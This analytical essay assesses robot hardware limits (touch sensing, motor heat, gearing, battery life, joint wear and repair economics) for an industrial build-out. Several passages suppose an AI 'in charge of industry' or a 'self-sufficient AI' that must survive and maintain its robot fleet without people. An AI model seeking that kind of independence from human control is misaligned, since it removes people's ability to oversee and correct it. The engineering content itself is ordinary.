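The first three have to sit at the surface of the hand, where they are easiest to damage. Wires to the fingertips must cross joints that bend with every grasp, and covering the whole hand takes far more wires than covering only the fingertips. A thick cover protects the sensors but blurs what they detect. Wettels (2008) described force-sensing arrays that engineers could not mount on curved fingertips or use around heavy loads, dust, fluids and sharp edges. Some newer materials were more sensitive, but their readings lagged so much that they might never let a robot correct its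 grip as quickly as a person does. Those devices are now obsolete, but a steelworks would still expose any artificial skin to most of the same hazards.

Good sensors would also have to work with a fast controller. *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* (Zangrandi, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed prosthetic hands and concluded that even the most innovative experimental designs were far worse than human hands at controlling slips.

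The fourth method uses the robot's motors as force sensors, without a skin. In 2016 robot makers began to adopt motors whose current is closely proportional to the force they apply, so the force can be worked out from the current. According to Quanta Magazine, these motors also absorb knocks that would break a conventional robot. They cannot replace skin entirely, as Brooks pointed out to a reader, because some of the sensing has to happen in the material that touches the object.

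Inference Magazine compares the human hand's 17,000 touch receptors with the 17 touch sensors on one robot hand and the 94 on another, from the Chinese company Unitree. These counts are only a rough guide to how much a hand can feel, because a maker might count a camera behind a soft pad as one sensor even though it can track the movement of thousands of points.

The strength figures in the same article are clearer but older. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. Robonaut 2, a humanoid that NASA sent to the International Space Station in 2011, could hold 9 kilograms in a hand, and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a British design common in research labs, could hold 4 kilograms. Strength is hard to fit into a robot hand because strong motors are bulky and a hand with many joints needs many motors. Designers can put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables,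 as muscles pull on tendons, but the cables stretch and wear. Binder thinks newer hands of this kind are narrowing the gap, though he agrees that no robot hand yet matches the human combination of force and dexterity.

Durability may matter more than peak strength. In September 2025 Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Factories mostly use suction cups and two-fingered grippers instead, and one German company, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 types of two-fingered gripper. These simple tools can be as strong as the job requires. Binder notes that some industrial arms carry 2,300 kilograms. Robots are therefore weak mainly where they need many small joints in a narrow space.

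Most of the experts who spoke to Quanta Magazine expect robots to need advances in both hardware and software, including better touch sensors and hands that are strong, light and flexible at once. None thought robots would need artificial muscles or another breakthrough in materials. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, went further and made the teleoperation argument himself, saying that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses". If these roboticists are right, most of the time needed to design better hands would go to engineering and testing.

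### People who work without touch

Brooks supports his argument with two videos from Johansson's laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with anaesthetic. She fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes about four times as long, but she does light one. The experiment therefore also supports Binder's argument that a clumsy hand controlled by a good mind can do most jobs.

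More careful experiments have had similar results. Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, numbed the thumb, index and middle fingers of 11 volunteers. All of them could still put metal pegs into holes only half a millimetre wider than the pegs, but they took longer and controlled the force less well. In one group, the eyes normally moved to the next target about 159 milliseconds ahead of the hand. With numb fingers, the lead shrank to about 73 milliseconds because the volunteers kept watching their hands, even when they were holding nothing. A robot with one camera on its wrist and another on its head could watch its hand and the next target at the same time.

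The grip also matters. In an earlier experiment, seven of ten people with numb fingertips dropped an object. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, however, volunteers who held a 665-gram device with three or five digits dropped nothing and used about their normal force. Earlier experiments had used a two-finger pinch and lighter objects, which may explain the difference. A machine could also make up for poor touch with a more secure grip, if there is room for one and the object can take the pressure.

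Some people learn to manage without touch better than others. In *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture*, Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) studied a man and two women who had lived for 15 to 40 years without touch or any sense of where their unseen arms and fingers were. They could lift most everyday objects if they watched their hands, but struggled with the smallest. The man raised a pencil from the table by pressing on its tip with a finger of his other hand. He rated only two of 18 everyday activities as difficult, while the women found the eight hardest difficult or impossible. Miall and colleagues also cite a patient with severe sensory loss who took about 14 minutes to complete a standard peg test, ten times as long as usual. Most robots have one advantage over these people, because sensors in their joints measure the position of every finger.

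Binder's most striking example is the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers that the wearer opens by pulling a cable with the shoulder. People farm, weld and do construction work with these hooks. They can feel the tension in the cable, but they have no skin at the point of contact and can't control the fingers separately.

A reader told Brooks about a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. He replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that she could not, for instance, find the right object in the inner pocket of a bag by feel. He added that many people without arms live great lives but could not do factory jobs unless somebody restructured the work.

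Binder expects that restructuring. Brooks is judging whether a humanoid can replace a worker in an unchanged job, while an AI in charge of industry could change the job, the tools and the product. The human cases do not show how much the AI would have to change, because people with disabilities choose work and methods that suit them. These cases also all involve a human brain, so they are better evidence of what an AGI could do with crude hands than of what robots can do today.

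### Connectors, cables and cloth

Many tools need no hand to hold them. A welding robot has the torch bolted to its wrist, and other machines wind tape at a set tension or join wires with ultrasound. A robot can squeeze out a line of sealant where a worker would press a sticky gasket into place. Instruments can also replace touch for measurement. A machinist's fingertip can feel a step of 0.025 millimetres, which an ordinary camera would miss but a measuring probe can detect.

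Manufacturers can also make objects easier for robots to handle. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and the suction cups that lift them developed together, until suction became the easiest way for robots to pick up such packages. Binder suggests that heavy equipment could be adapted in the same way, with pins that guide each module into position and connectors made for a machine to grip.

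Existing equipment is harder for robots to work on. An electrician may reach behind a panel, find a socket by feel and push in a plug without seeing it. A camera helps only if it fits beside the gripper. CATL's humanoids already plug flexible connectors into battery packs, but on a production line, where the factory controls how each pack arrives. Some jobs done out of sight also need a hard push. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free, so a robot might have to clamp itself to the equipment's frame first, which takes up more space.

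Robots struggle to assemble cable harnesses even in a well-lit factory. A harness is the branching bundle of wires that connects the electrical parts of a car or machine. Workers usually lay the wires one by one around pegs on a large board, then tape the bundle and fit clips to it. This work is hard to automate partly because wires bend unpredictably. There was also an economic reason, according to Binder. Harnesses came in so many variants, and labour was so cheap, that machines built for one layout seldom paid off. Laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps.

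Cloth, hoses and rubber seals also bend unpredictably. Binder divides the problem into predicting how the material will move, which an AGI should do about as well as a person, and reacting at the moment of contact, which may require better sensors. If he is right, better control alone would solve much of the problem. Physical Intelligence's success with laundry supports this, although mistakes in folding a shirt do less harm than mistakes in fitting a seal.

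Nobody has counted how much industrial work falls into these groups. Installation and repair make up about 6 percent of the labour in Binder's inventory, and he thinks feel, soft materials or force in awkward places matter in only a minority of those tasks. Harness assembly adds some factory work. The total roughly fits his guess that today's machines could not do a few percent of all tasks.

The importance of these tasks also depends on how much other production relies on them. Robots, vehicles and machine tools all contain wiring harnesses, so an economy that could not assemble them could not build more of its own machines. People could do that work during an industrial explosion, if they were willing. A self-sufficient AI would have to automate it, or redesign its machines to use circuit boards and a few standard cables that a gripper could handle.

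## How do motors, heat and batteries limit a robot's work?

Robot fingers are weak because strong motors do not fit inside them. Arms and legs have room for larger motors, but motors overheat when they work hard for long, and a robot that moves around also has to carry its own energy. An AGI would face the heat and energy limits too, although it might find ways to produce less heat and waste less energy.

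### How torque heats a motor

An electric motor turns because current in its windings, which are coils of copper wire, creates a magnetic field that pushes against magnets. The torque is proportional to the current. But the copper resists the current and heats up in proportion to the current squared. For a motor that produces torque *k* per unit of current *I* and has a winding resistance *R*:

- torque = *k* × *I*
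- heat per second = *I*² × *R* = torque² × *R*/*k*²

Twice the torque therefore takes twice the current and makes four times the heat.

In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured how motor heat rises with torque on the Go2, a 16-kilogram four-legged robot made by Unitree. By their figures, a hip motor gives off about 49 watts of heat at a joint torque of 10 newton-metres, roughly enough to hold a one-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre arm. At 20 newton-metres it gives off about 198 watts.

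A joint's motor can heat up even when the joint isn't moving. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so a robot holding a heavy box in place does no mechanical work. But its motors need current to keep the box from falling, and all the electrical power they draw turns into heat. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a test of this on a small research robot. Researchers gave the robot a load its legs could not move and kept the knee motors pushing. After about 30 minutes, one of the weaker motors reached its 72 °C limit and shut down.

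Short bursts are less of a problem, because the metal takes time to warm up. At constant torque, a motor heats quickly at first and then more slowly, until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. After time *t*, its temperature has risen by approximately *F* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)), where *F* is the final rise and *T* is a time constant. In *RAIPAL*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to a humanoid arm they had built in South Korea. *T* ranged from 14 to 20 minutes across the arm's seven joints, and is the time each joint took to reach almost two thirds of its final temperature rise.

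A motor's continuous torque is the most it can sustain indefinitely without overheating. It can go well above that briefly. The arm's shoulder actuators can produce 180 newton-metres for 26 seconds, but only 56 for half an hour. The higher torque is about three times the lower one and generates about ten times the heat. According to *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025), makers' peak figures often describe bursts of less than half a second, whereas climbing stairs or lifting boxes repeatedly takes minutes of sustained torque. A robot with a high peak torque may therefore have to stop partway through such a job.

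Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that the copper coil in one company's robot-joint motors can reach 155 °C. The magnets tolerate less heat. Robot makers do not disclose which magnet grades they use, but Alden thinks two common ones are likely, with limits of 120 °C and 150 °C. If the coil gets too hot, the insulation on its wire breaks down and it can short-circuit. Overheated magnets permanently lose some of their strength, so the motor then needs more current for the same torque. Copper's resistance also rises with temperature, so the same current produces more heat in a hot coil. According to figures from Ségas and colleagues, a coil at 85 °C produces 24 percent more heat than one at 25 °C.

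Robots usually switch off their motors before the motors reach these limits. The Go2 shuts down when the temperature reading for any one of its 12 motors reaches about 86 °C, even if the other 11 are cool.

### The gearing trade-off

With a reducer of gear ratio *N*, the motor needs only 1/*N* of the joint's torque, so its winding produces only 1/*N*² of the heat. Ignoring friction, a 10-to-1 reducer would cut the heat by a factor of 100.

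But the joint turns more slowly and becomes harder to push from outside. An outside push has to spin the motor's rotor *N* times as fast as the joint, and the gears multiply the rotor's resistance by *N* again. *Stanford Doggo* (2019), which describes an open-source four-legged robot, therefore multiplies the rotor's inertia by *N*² to find the inertia felt at the joint.

The table applies these rules to the shoulder motor that Kim and colleagues built with a 22-to-1 reducer. The other two rows show what the same motor would do with different gears, ignoring friction. The table gives inertia as the equivalent weight fixed one metre from the joint.

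| Gear ratio | Heat for the same joint torque | Motor's inertia, as a weight at one metre | Top speed of the joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.33 to 1 | 9 times as much | 6 grams | 6.1 turns per second |
| 22 to 1 (as built) | 1 | 58 grams | 2 turns per second |
| 100 to 1 | about 1/20 | 1.2 kilograms | less than half a turn per second |

An extra 1.2 kilograms matters most when the robot hits something. The rotor keeps pushing after the hand or foot has stopped, and the gears and frame take the shock. *Alternative Metrics to Select Motors for Quasi-Direct Drive Actuators* (2022) explains that a legged robot with too much inertia in its joints could damage itself by walking. Outside forces also have to overcome this inertia before they affect the motor, so the motor's current becomes a poorer measure of contact, which is a disadvantage for robots that sense force through their motors instead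 of skin. *Tello Leg* (2022) concludes that designers can't keep raising the gear ratio, because the joint's resistance to being pushed back grows faster than its strength.

Very high gear ratios have another drawback in a leg that swings back and forth. The motor has to accelerate its own rotor at every step, which takes more torque as the gear ratio *N* rises, while the torque needed to carry the load falls. An intermediate ratio therefore needs the least power. In an example from Avik De's *The Secret to Marathon-Winning Humanoid Robots* (2026), that ratio is 30 to 1.

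Humanoid makers mostly choose between two kinds of drive. A strain wave gear, or harmonic drive, has a flexible toothed cup inside a rigid toothed ring. The motor turns an oval plug that presses the cup against the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, which gives a ratio of 100 to 1. The gear is compact and precise, but the joint barely yields when something pushes it. A low-ratio drive, or quasi-direct drive, uses light gearing, so the joint yields easily and moves fast, but the motor has to be larger and heavier because it must produce more of the torque itself.

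Alden finds that Western humanoids tend to use strain wave gears while Chinese ones tend to use low-ratio drives, partly because Chinese companies can buy magnets cheaply and want to avoid paying for precision reducers. So neither design is clearly better for the work, and an AI in charge of production could choose whichever parts were easier to get.

A robot could also combine high and low gear ratios. The arm built by Kim and colleagues has 22-to-1 drives in the shoulder and elbow, where it needs force, and faster 7.33-to-1 drives in the forearm. A linkage at the elbow gives more torque when the arm is bent and more speed when it is straight. The arm weighs 8.9 kilograms. It handled a 20-kilogram weight for a minute, and its end reached 20.6 metres per second in a throwing motion. It also drove ten nails with seven blows each, without visible damage. This suggests that the humanoids that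 struggled with nails in August need better control more than stronger arms. It doesn't show that a robot could do carpentry, because engineers had planned every motion in advance and positioned the nails.

### Alternatives to electric motors

Agility Robotics makes a humanoid called Digit. In its *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* (2026), the company's Jonathan Hurst expects electric motors to remain the main source of movement. He considers artificial muscles made of polymers "still far away". He also thinks hydraulic and pneumatic actuators, which use pressurised liquid or air, have basic flaws in efficiency and performance that rule them out for humanoids. Excavators have used hydraulics for decades, but they are heavy and carry a large engine to run the pump.

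Hurst expects new shapes, magnetic materials and manufacturing methods to give motors much more torque for their weight. He still thinks every large robot will need gears, because strength grows more slowly than weight as a machine gets bigger. Doubling every dimension of a robot would make it eight times as heavy, but the cross-sections that carry the load would be only four times as large. Hurst has a financial interest in Agility, so his forecast of useful humanoids deserves some caution, but he has no obvious reason to understate the alternatives to gears, which any company can buy.

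Motors without permanent magnets already drive some electric cars. Alden writes that they are less suited to robots because they need current to maintain their magnetic field, so they produce more heat and drain the battery faster when a joint holds still. Motors with cheap ferrite magnets could work in most joints, but they are about 30 percent heavier for the same torque and would be hard to fit into a hand.

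### What better control and cooling can do

Poor control can cause much of a robot's heat. Ségas and colleagues had a Go2 walk at one metre per second with a five-kilogram load. With a controller trained in simulation without taking heat into account, the robot overheated after 19 minutes. With a new controller, it walked for 174 minutes and covered 10 kilometres before its battery ran out, and its hottest motor was still 14 degrees below the limit.

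Motors take tens of minutes to overheat, but a practice run in simulation lasts only seconds, so the temperatures during a run don't show which movements would cause overheating. Researchers used the forces and speeds of each stride to calculate how hot each motor would eventually get if the robot kept walking that way, and penalised the learning program for the hottest motors. The robot learned to walk on straighter legs instead of crouching, and its power consumption fell from 244 to 142 watts.

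The improvement looks large partly because the earlier controller was poor. Unitree's own software kept an unloaded robot walking for about two hours. In simulation, a simple penalty on torque would also have kept the hottest motor at about 80 °C with the five-kilogram load, just under the limit. Still, both methods change only how the robot is controlled and need no new parts. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) similarly got another loaded four-legged robot to walk for over 27 minutes instead of about seven. An AGI could presumably find such improvements quickly for any robot it controlled, but the motors would still have to supply enough torque to hold up the robot and its load.

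Two-legged robots overheat as well. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 that raced at the August robot games in Beijing. In early trials, its motors cut out after about 50 metres and it fell. The team trained it to use less torque at the hips, fitted metal plates to carry heat away and limited its speed. It then ran 1,500 metres in 7 minutes 44 seconds. Near the finish, the electronics that drive its motors were at 119 °C, 11 degrees below the robot's shutdown temperature. Heat limited its speed in every race, including the 100 metres.

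With liquid cooling, a walking robot can work at high power for most of an hour without overheating. In April 2026, a humanoid with liquid-cooled motors, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record. In PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026), one of Honor's engineers suggests that the same technology could be used in industry. The pump and liquid add weight and cost, and the pump uses some power.

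People also tire when they hold a load without moving. Kim and colleagues compared their robot arm with a standard human endurance curve, in which a person can hold about 15 percent of their maximum force indefinitely. One of the arm's shoulder joints can hold 64 newton-metres continuously, which is 56 percent of the maximum for the strong man they used as a reference and almost four times what he can sustain. The arm would outlast a person at nearly every load they considered.

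Much of that comparison comes from a model of how the joints heat up, though the arm did move a five-kilogram disc for 25 minutes without overheating. The arm has no hand yet, and a hand would use up some of the torque at every joint above it. With good gearing and cooling, heat does not have to make a robot arm weaker than a human one. A robot that works around the clock does not need a nightly break to cool down, because its motors reach a steady temperature within an hour or so.

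### How long a battery lasts

The Chinese robot maker UBTech said in July 2026 that full-size humanoids typically run for only two to four hours, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). It was responding to criticism of the battery life of one of its robots. The business newspaper 第一财经 gives the same range in *人形机器人现“电量焦虑” 行业正在积极探索换电等不同路线* (2026) and notes that this is shorter than a normal factory shift.

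The working time a robot loses depends on how long its battery takes to charge as well as how long it lasts. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes the battery of the Figure 03, a 61-kilogram humanoid. The battery stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours and lasts five hours at what the company calls peak performance, which implies an average power of 460 watts. It charges at up to 2 kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 69 minutes. The robot therefore works five hours in each cycle of a little over six, or about 19.5 hours a day.

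Keeping one post filled day and night takes 1 + (charging time/working time) robots. The Figure 03 charges for 1.15 hours and works for 5, so each post needs 1.23 robots, or 123 for a hundred posts. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since batteries charge more slowly when nearly full and the robot has to walk to the charger. If heavy work doubled its power consumption, the battery would last two and a half hours and each post would need 1.46 robots.

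| Robot | Work per charge | Time to charge or swap | Robots per post, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | Two minutes per minute of charging | | 1.5 |
| Figure 03 | 5 hours | at least 69 minutes | 1.23 |
| Digit 5 (design target) | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.1 |
| UBTech Walker S3 | up to 8 hours | 30 seconds | about 1 |

All four rows use the makers' own figures. The Digit figures come from the Chinese technology site IT之家, which reports in *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026) that early trials of Digit 5 should begin in the first half of 2027. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) describes a robot whose two batteries can be replaced without shutting it down. The 30-second swap time comes from Faisal's *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (2026), which adds that each battery should last 3,000 charges.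 At three charges a day, the owner would have to replace each battery within three years.

A self-sufficient AI would need robots that change batteries without a person's help. Gonzales reports that one Chinese humanoid already does this (*Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*, 2026). Shaik expects Samsung to show another in early 2027, with a swap time of ten minutes (*Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries*, 2026). Swapping requires spare batteries and chargers, but these are much simpler to make than spare robots.

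One person cannot work around the clock either. Filling a post for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A robot working at a quarter of human speed would do 42 hours' worth of human work in a week if it never stopped, or about 34 with charging breaks like the Figure 03's. A Figure 03 working 19.5 hours a day would use about nine kilowatt-hours, compared with about 2.9 for a person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the robot's electricity would cost less than a dollar a day.

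### Which work the limits affect

Batteries and compact motors are problems for robots that have to carry everything with them. As Friedrich (2026) explains in *AI can’t outrun a humanoid’s hardware*, an industrial arm bolted to the floor can have thick power cables, a separate electronics cabinet and extra cooling. It can also have much bigger motors, since the floor carries the weight. Some arms can therefore lift over a hundred times the 20-kilogram payload that Figure gives for its humanoid. Friedrich works for a company that sells chips for robot motors, but the contrast between fixed arms and humanoids doesn't depend on any product.

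Battery life and the heat limits of humanoid joints would not hold back the factory work that Binder assigns to fixed arms and specialised machines. A heavy field machine such as an excavator can burn fuel, or run on a power cable if it stays within one site. Self-driving mining trucks carry far more than any humanoid and don't need small joint motors.

The limits matter more for repair and for field work in places that large machines can't reach. Suppose a robot has to carry a 30-kilogram pump up a ladder and hold it in position while another robot tightens the bolts. Its motors must produce high torque during the climb and then steady torque to hold the pump. A hoist could lift the pump, a stand could support it, and a brake could lock a joint without using current. But somebody has to bring the hoist, and a locked joint can't make the small corrections needed to line up the bolts.

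Motors can do even less in hot workplaces. A motor that has to stay below 86 °C can warm up by 60 degrees in a room at 26 °C, but by only 36 degrees beside a furnace where the air is at 50 °C. Beside the furnace it can give off only 60 percent as much heat, and since the heat it produces rises with the square of torque, its continuous torque falls to about 77 percent of what it was in the cooler room. Travel also uses up battery time. If a robot with a five-hour battery needed an hour to walk to a damaged power line and an hour to walk back, it would have three hours left for the repair. A truck could take it there with a generator and a stack of charged batteries, but the truck would be one more machine to build.

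In most of these cases the remedy is more equipment of a known kind, so the main effect is a delay while it is built, which may be short. If the number of robots doubled every year, needing 23 percent more robots would add less than four months, and needing 50 percent more would add about seven. These figures cover only the hours lost to charging, and a robot with a worn-out joint would be out of work for longer.

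## How long do robot joints last, and who repairs them?

Lee says in his conversation with Cotra that a prototype humanoid might need repairs after a few days of use, while a person can work for 10 to 30 years and heal from injuries such as a cut finger. If future robots were that fragile, an AI with millions of them might still need people to keep them running.

### How joints wear out

When two gear teeth meet or a ball rolls through a bearing, the load presses on a tiny patch of metal. After millions of contacts, cracks form near the surface and spread until flakes break off, a process called fatigue. The flakes mix with the grease and scratch other surfaces.

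A small change in load makes a large difference to how long a joint lasts. A bearing's rated life is the point by which 10 percent of bearings like it will have failed. For ball bearings, engineers estimate it as (*C*/*P*)³ million turns, where *P* is the load and *C* is the load at which the rated life is one million turns. Halving the load therefore makes the rated life eight times as long, and adding a quarter to the load roughly halves it. Makers of robot reducers use similar formulas, and their ratings at full load are typically several thousand hours, or about a year of nearly nonstop work. Most joints carry less than their full load most of the time, so they should last longer.

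A humanoid also has more joints that can fail. Friedrich gives six or seven for an industrial arm and 30 or more for a humanoid. If each joint had a 10 percent chance of failing within its rated life, and failures were independent, a six-joint arm would have a 53 percent chance of getting through that period without a failure, and a 30-joint humanoid would have a 4 percent chance.

Walking also puts a sudden load on the leg's gears each time a foot lands. Agility Robotics' Jonathan Hurst expects large joints to use cycloidal reducers, in which a disc with rounded lobes rolls against a ring of pins and several lobes share the load. He says they resist wear well even under regular impacts. Agility uses its own cycloidal actuators in the legs of its new Digit 5 robot, so he has a stake in the design. Hurst also wants feet that land on the heel and absorb some of the shock, unlike the flat metal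 plates on many of today's robots.

Cables wear out from repeated bending. The cable, or tendon, that pulls a robot's finger runs around tight curves, where its strands rub together and break one by one. Hurst accepts that tendons are not durable and expects owners to replace them regularly, like the soles of shoes. Electrical wires that cross a joint also bend with every movement, and their copper strands eventually snap.

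Grease slows the wear in gears and bearings, and rubber seals keep it in. Heat hardens the rubber and breaks down the grease. Once a seal leaks, the joint loses grease and dust gets in, which turns the remaining grease into a grinding paste. Robots in mines, steelworks and building sites would face more heat and dust than robots in warehouses. Fingertips are exposed in all of these places. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) says that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip, but that none has made them withstand heavy use.

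An AGI could slow some of this wear without new parts by moving the robot in ways that put less load on its joints. According to the bearing formula, 20 percent less load would nearly double a joint's life. The AGI could also watch for rising motor current or unusual vibration and replace a bearing before its flakes ruined the gears. But it couldn't stop cables from bending or keep dust out of a steelworks.

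### What the service records cover

Factories commonly keep a fixed industrial arm for ten years or more. The arm stands on a solid floor, so its joints don't absorb the impact of footsteps, and engineers can choose its motions to keep the loads within its limits. Humanoids have much shorter track records, partly because few of them do industrial work. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住*, a commentary in a Beijing newspaper (程, 2026). Only about 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses.

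Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment at a plant in South Carolina, where Figure 02 robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto welding fixtures. The robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, for over 1,250 hours in total. The forearm was the hardware part that failed most often, because it had to fit three directions of movement into a tight, hot space. For the next model, Figure removed a forearm circuit board and the cables that moved with the wrist, and connected the wrist motors directly to the main computer.

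Figure describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no count. It had aimed for the robots to place more than 99 percent of parts correctly and to need no human help during a shift, but Assembly Magazine points out that Figure published no data on how well they met these goals. The deployment also put little strain on the robots' legs. Figure estimates that they took about 1.2 million steps, which a robot walking nonstop at two steps a second would take in about a week.

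Agility's Digit has a much longer record, with more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility assumes that each Digit 5 will last five years, and 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) reports that the robot is meant to work more than 20 hours a day. To last five years at 20 hours a day, one Digit 5 would have to work 36,500 hours, over half the total for all Digits so far.

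The fleet's total is little help in estimating how long one robot lasts. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) notes that nobody publishes the hours per robot, the share of time robots are available or the share of tasks that need a person. One hint that some Digits have not lasted five years is that Agility wrote off $2.8 million in 2025 from equipment that consisted mostly of deployed robots. Agility did not disclose what it had written off, but Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, interprets the write-off as early retirement of older models. If so, those robots may have become obsolete before they wore out.

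Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each Digit robot. If a Digit broke down every week, that would leave less than $300 for each repair, so the company must be planning for far fewer breakdowns. But Agility made this forecast while it was seeking investors, and it had built only about ten Digit 5 robots by November 2026.

Tesla has had trouble with both joints and hands. In July 2025, DIGITIMES reported that the company had paused orders for parts for its Optimus robot while it revised the hardware, and listed short-lived transmissions among the robot's problems. Tesla also dropped its goal of building at least 5,000 robots in 2025. *Optimus Bot* (heise online), citing The Information, links that decision to problems with the hands. In April 2026, Elon Musk said a hand design with 25 actuators "ultimately didn't work", according to BASENOR's *Tesla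 Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed* (2026). The reports give no lifetimes in hours, and the hand could have failed for reasons other than wear.

Recent public trials have been too short to show how long robot joints last. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, describes six humanoids that worked in a Shanghai shop in November. Four completed a 24-hour shift. One of the other two could not get around a full rubbish bin and left the shop, and the other could not stock shelves. Both failures sound like control problems rather than worn joints. In the same week, Xiaomi ran two humanoids for eight hours in a factory and reported no malfunctions.

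By 2028, the city of Beijing wants humanoids to work for an average of more than 2,000 hours between failures and to have a design life of more than five years. These targets give some idea of what officials consider achievable. At 20 hours a day, 2,000 hours is 100 days, which is far longer than a week between breakdowns but far shorter than the decades a person can work.

### What a weekly breakdown would cost

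In a discussion with Cotra, Lee argues that a robot would not be economically viable if a motor in its elbow wore out after a week and the robot had to go back to the factory, even if factories could make such robots cheaply in large numbers. His view comes partly from watching Starship, a company whose delivery robots are simple boxes on wheels. He had expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later they were not. He can't say exactly why, but he suspects that reliability, repairs and the cost of human maintenance staff were part of the reason.

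Binder assumes a mass-produced robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour. If it works nearly all the time, it produces about $260,000 of value a year, or $5,000 a week, so it repays its cost in six weeks. A robot that broke beyond repair after one week would lose $25,000. But Lee's robot needs only a new elbow motor, so its profit or loss depends on how much the replacement costs and how long it takes.

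At Binder's prices, a robot that breaks down every week could still pay for itself if repairs were cheap. Suppose it works for a week, then spends a week travelling to the factory and back, and each repair costs $1,000 including transport. It would earn $4,000 every two weeks after repair costs and repay its price in 15 weeks. If each repair cost more than $5,000, it would never repay its price.

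Slow work affects the payback time much more. A robot that works at a third of human speed earns only about $1,670 a week, so it needs 18 weeks to repay its price even if it never breaks down. With a $1,000 repair every second week, it would need about 90 weeks. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) reports a JPMorgan estimate that current humanoids do about half as much as a person. The table gives the payback time for different prices and speeds, before repairs and running costs. The $150,000 price is Sankar's figure for the parts of one Digit.

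| Price of the robot | Output compared with a person | Working hours to repay the price | Weeks of nonstop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | The same | 1,000 | 6 |
| $30,000 | Half | 2,000 | 12 |
| $30,000 | A third | 3,000 | 18 |
| $150,000 | The same | 5,000 | 30 |
| $150,000 | A third | 15,000 | 89 |

If one robot had worked all 1,250 hours at BMW, it would have reached the payback point in the first row but in none of the others. Figure has not said how many robots shared the work. A robot can also break down before the payback point and still pay for itself, as long as repairs cost much less than it earns between them.

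Current humanoids are far from a six-week payback. Agility estimates that a Digit 5 would cost its buyer about $400,000 over five years, including software and maintenance. Minevich reports that the robot would have to work more than 2,700 hours a year to be cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour. The logistics company GXO has used Digits since 2024, and its chief executive says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids but expects one in a couple of years. High prices explain much of the gap, and they should fall if production grows.

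The $30 an hour is also what a person's work costs today. If robots became plentiful, an hour of their work would be worth less, and each robot would take longer to repay its price. An AI that had to survive without people would need to work out whether its robots could keep themselves running and still have time for everything else, instead of comparing them with human wages.

### How much of a fleet would repairs take up?

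That depends on three quantities, all measured in hours:

- *M* is how long a robot works, on average, before it breaks down.
- *h* is how much robot labour each repair takes.
- *d* is how long the broken robot is out of action.

Each robot repeatedly works for *M* hours and is then out of action for *d* hours. Other robots in the fleet must spend *h* hours on each repair, so the share of the fleet available for other work is (*M* − *h*)/(*M* + *d*).

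The table uses an illustrative ten hours of labour at human speed for each repair, because nobody has published real figures for humanoids. Charging breaks would reduce every share in the last column.

| Example | *M* | *h* | *d* | Out of action | Repairing others | Free for other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's target, repair on site | 2,000 | 10 | 24 | 1% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Weekly breakdown, repair on site | 168 | 10 | 24 | 12.5% | 5% | 82% |
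| Weekly breakdown, a week at the factory | 168 | 10 | 168 | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| The same, with repairs at a third of human speed | 168 | 30 | 168 | 50% | 9% | 41% |

In Lee's example, most of the lost working time comes from sending the robot away for repair. The fleet would need about twice as many robots to do the same work, a heavy burden but not enough to make the fleet collapse. With repairs on site, even weekly breakdowns would put less than a fifth of the fleet out of service.

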